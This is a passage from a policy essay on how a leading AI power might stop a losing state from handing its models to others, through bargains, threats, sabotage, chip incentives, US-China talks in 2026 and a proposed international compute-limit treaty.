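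Sharing knowledge can persuade a laggard to stop its research in some cases where paying it cannot. In an invented example, the leader's knowledge stands at 100 and the laggard's at 80, a year of research adds 10 points, and a laggard more than 30 points behind can no longer compete. If the leader pays the laggard each year to stop its research, the gap grows to 30 after one year and 40 after two. The laggard can then no longer threaten to start again, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader instead shares 10 points' worth of discoveries each year, the gap stays at 20 and the laggard can always go back to racing. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research.

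The leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind and early AI advances bring little benefit. If early advances are valuable and the stakes of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. The situation in 2026 looks more like the second case, so a country far behind, which is the one most likely to think it has lost, would have too little to bargain with.

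Stafford and Trager also find that neither side has to observe the other perfectly. They compare their bargain to the NPT, and think the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear help was probably important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons. Ukraine is an awkward example of a successful bargain, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders and later invaded it. A government considering an American or Chinese assurance about AI would remember that broken promise.

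The model has only two players, and the laggard promises to limit its research. A promise not to give an AI system to a third country would be harder to check than a promise to limit research. The arrangement could also backfire if relations later broke down, because the leader would have spent years improving what the laggard could give away.

The United States already lets China buy some older technology. The H200 is the best American chip that China may buy, and Trump has suggested that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This differs from the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, because China is not known to have promised any restraint in return, and its few orders suggest that it doesn't want to depend on American goodwill.

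### Threats against the giver or the recipient

A winner could also threaten to punish a transfer. If *q* is the chance of punishment after a transfer, *r* the chance of punishment without one, and *L* the loss it causes, the deterrent is worth

(*q* − *r*) × *L*.

The earlier sketch of a losing state's decision assumed that the winner never made mistakes, so the deterrent was worth the full 5 units. If the winner detects only 20% of transfers and wrongly punishes 10% of states that shared nothing, the deterrent is worth 0.5. Harsher punishment would strengthen the deterrent, but it would also do more harm to innocent states. The winner might do better by improving its intelligence and not punishing on suspicion alone.

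A loud threat can backfire by showing the loser how much the winner fears a transfer, and so how much the loser might get for promising not to make one. Leaders with nothing to lose might even see the threat as a reason to go ahead with the transfer.

Threatening the recipient may work better, since it still has a country to protect. The winner could impose sanctions or travel bans, and in the worst case bomb the recipient's data centres. But a recipient that expects an attack has more reason to want a model that could help it defend itself, and to hide that it has one. The winner could also turn a friend into an enemy by attacking, as Britain did when it shelled the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir. Barnett adds that leaders may be unwilling to commit to military action, in which case others have little reason to believe the threat.

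### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers could deter each other from racing ahead in AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Barnett and Scher describe it, AI development stays slow because each country threatens to sabotage the others' projects. The threat alone could be enough, without anyone carrying it out.

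Barnett and Scher see advantages in this arrangement because it would slow AI development and needs little cooperation, but they doubt that it would be stable. Countries would have to be able to see what their rivals are building and damage it. They think both are probably possible today because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but new training methods could change this. Laboratories would also have to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, but not so secure that rival states couldn't watch and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high, because one side could answer a small act of sabotage with a larger one.

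Sabotage has a more basic weakness as a way to prevent transfers. Destroying a data centre can stop the loser from training its next model, but copies of the last one stored elsewhere would survive. A loser that expects an attack has good reason to store its weights abroad, and the host may then keep them. Sabotage could therefore cause the transfer it was meant to prevent. It makes more sense against a state that has not yet trained a model worth sharing.

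The attacker could also target the recipient's computers, since weights are useless without chips. One large data centre would be easier to target than a model running on a few servers in many buildings.

### Offers to the recipient

The winner can also make other countries a better offer than the loser can. A country with hosted access to the best model has less need for the second best, and one that needs chips may accept conditions to get them.

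In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes encouraging countries to accept international inspection of how they regulate frontier AI by letting only those that pass import the most advanced chips. Controlling chips may be easier than controlling nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each type of equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

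The proposal is about training, and Belfield says it would be much less convincing if developers no longer needed huge amounts of computing power to make progress. A recipient of a losing state's model only has to run it, which is harder for inspectors to notice. The leader could add a condition against running models from certain sources, but would then need much more intrusive inspections.

An offer of chips can also backfire because the recipient needs chips to run the loser's model. It could take the winner's chips and secretly accept the loser's weights too. Other countries might start talking to the loser just to get a better offer from the winner. A country that expects the winner to cut off supplies later might hoard chips now. Barnett warns that states could similarly stockpile chips if they expect a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

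In November 2026 Washington moved towards offering other countries less. A few days after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centres, Trump said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24, *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). He suggested that exporting advanced chips had helped other countries catch up. A ban would leave those countries with fewer chips to run anyone's models. It would also give them a reason to accept Chinese chips and models, which might make them less willing to refuse a transfer from China later.

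### Limits that both sides accept

The United States and China talked about AI repeatedly in 2026, but the public results hardly touch on transfers. The closest thing to a limit came from the Beijing summit in May. Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* links the protocol to alarm over software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found.

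Such a protocol would be hard to reconcile with China's open releases. If Beijing took the aim seriously, it would have to keep its strongest models closed. Either side could still give a model to an allied government, because the protocol would cover only non-state actors.

On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a mechanism for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Boston 25 News, *Bessent*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the next summit, Bessent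 listed its aims: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. He did not list keeping models away from other states or groups.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not start major military operations by itself. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted more than a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

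China's account of the meeting was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither government announced a breakthrough. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By then Trump would be less able to make promises, because the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

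The talks could still help indirectly. A channel for reporting incidents could let one side ask the other about a suspected transfer before retaliating. But a government that had secretly given away a model would be very unlikely to admit it, and the other side would know that.

A much more ambitious agreement would stop the race before either side had lost it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in early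 2025, took roughly four times the upper limit. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because these would let developers make dangerous models while staying under the limit.

The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H200s, which have the same computing power as H100s, have enough memory to hold the weights of Kimi K3. A small group that received a large model could therefore hide one slow copy of it below the limit. The rule would stop a national programme, because it could not hide the 8,000 H200s that would run 1,000 agents at a reasonable speed.

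Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and the world would lose some benefits of AI. They also concede that the political will does not exist yet. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Even a joint pause would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two powers enforced it worldwide.

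Negotiating such an agreement could also prompt transfers, because a state that expected a ban might send copies of its best model to an ally before inspectors arrived. The agreement would also have to hold during a war, when a transfer is most tempting. Barnett argues that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy infeasible and might push both sides to develop more advanced AI. Inspectors would presumably have to leave when such a war began, and both governments would still have their models.
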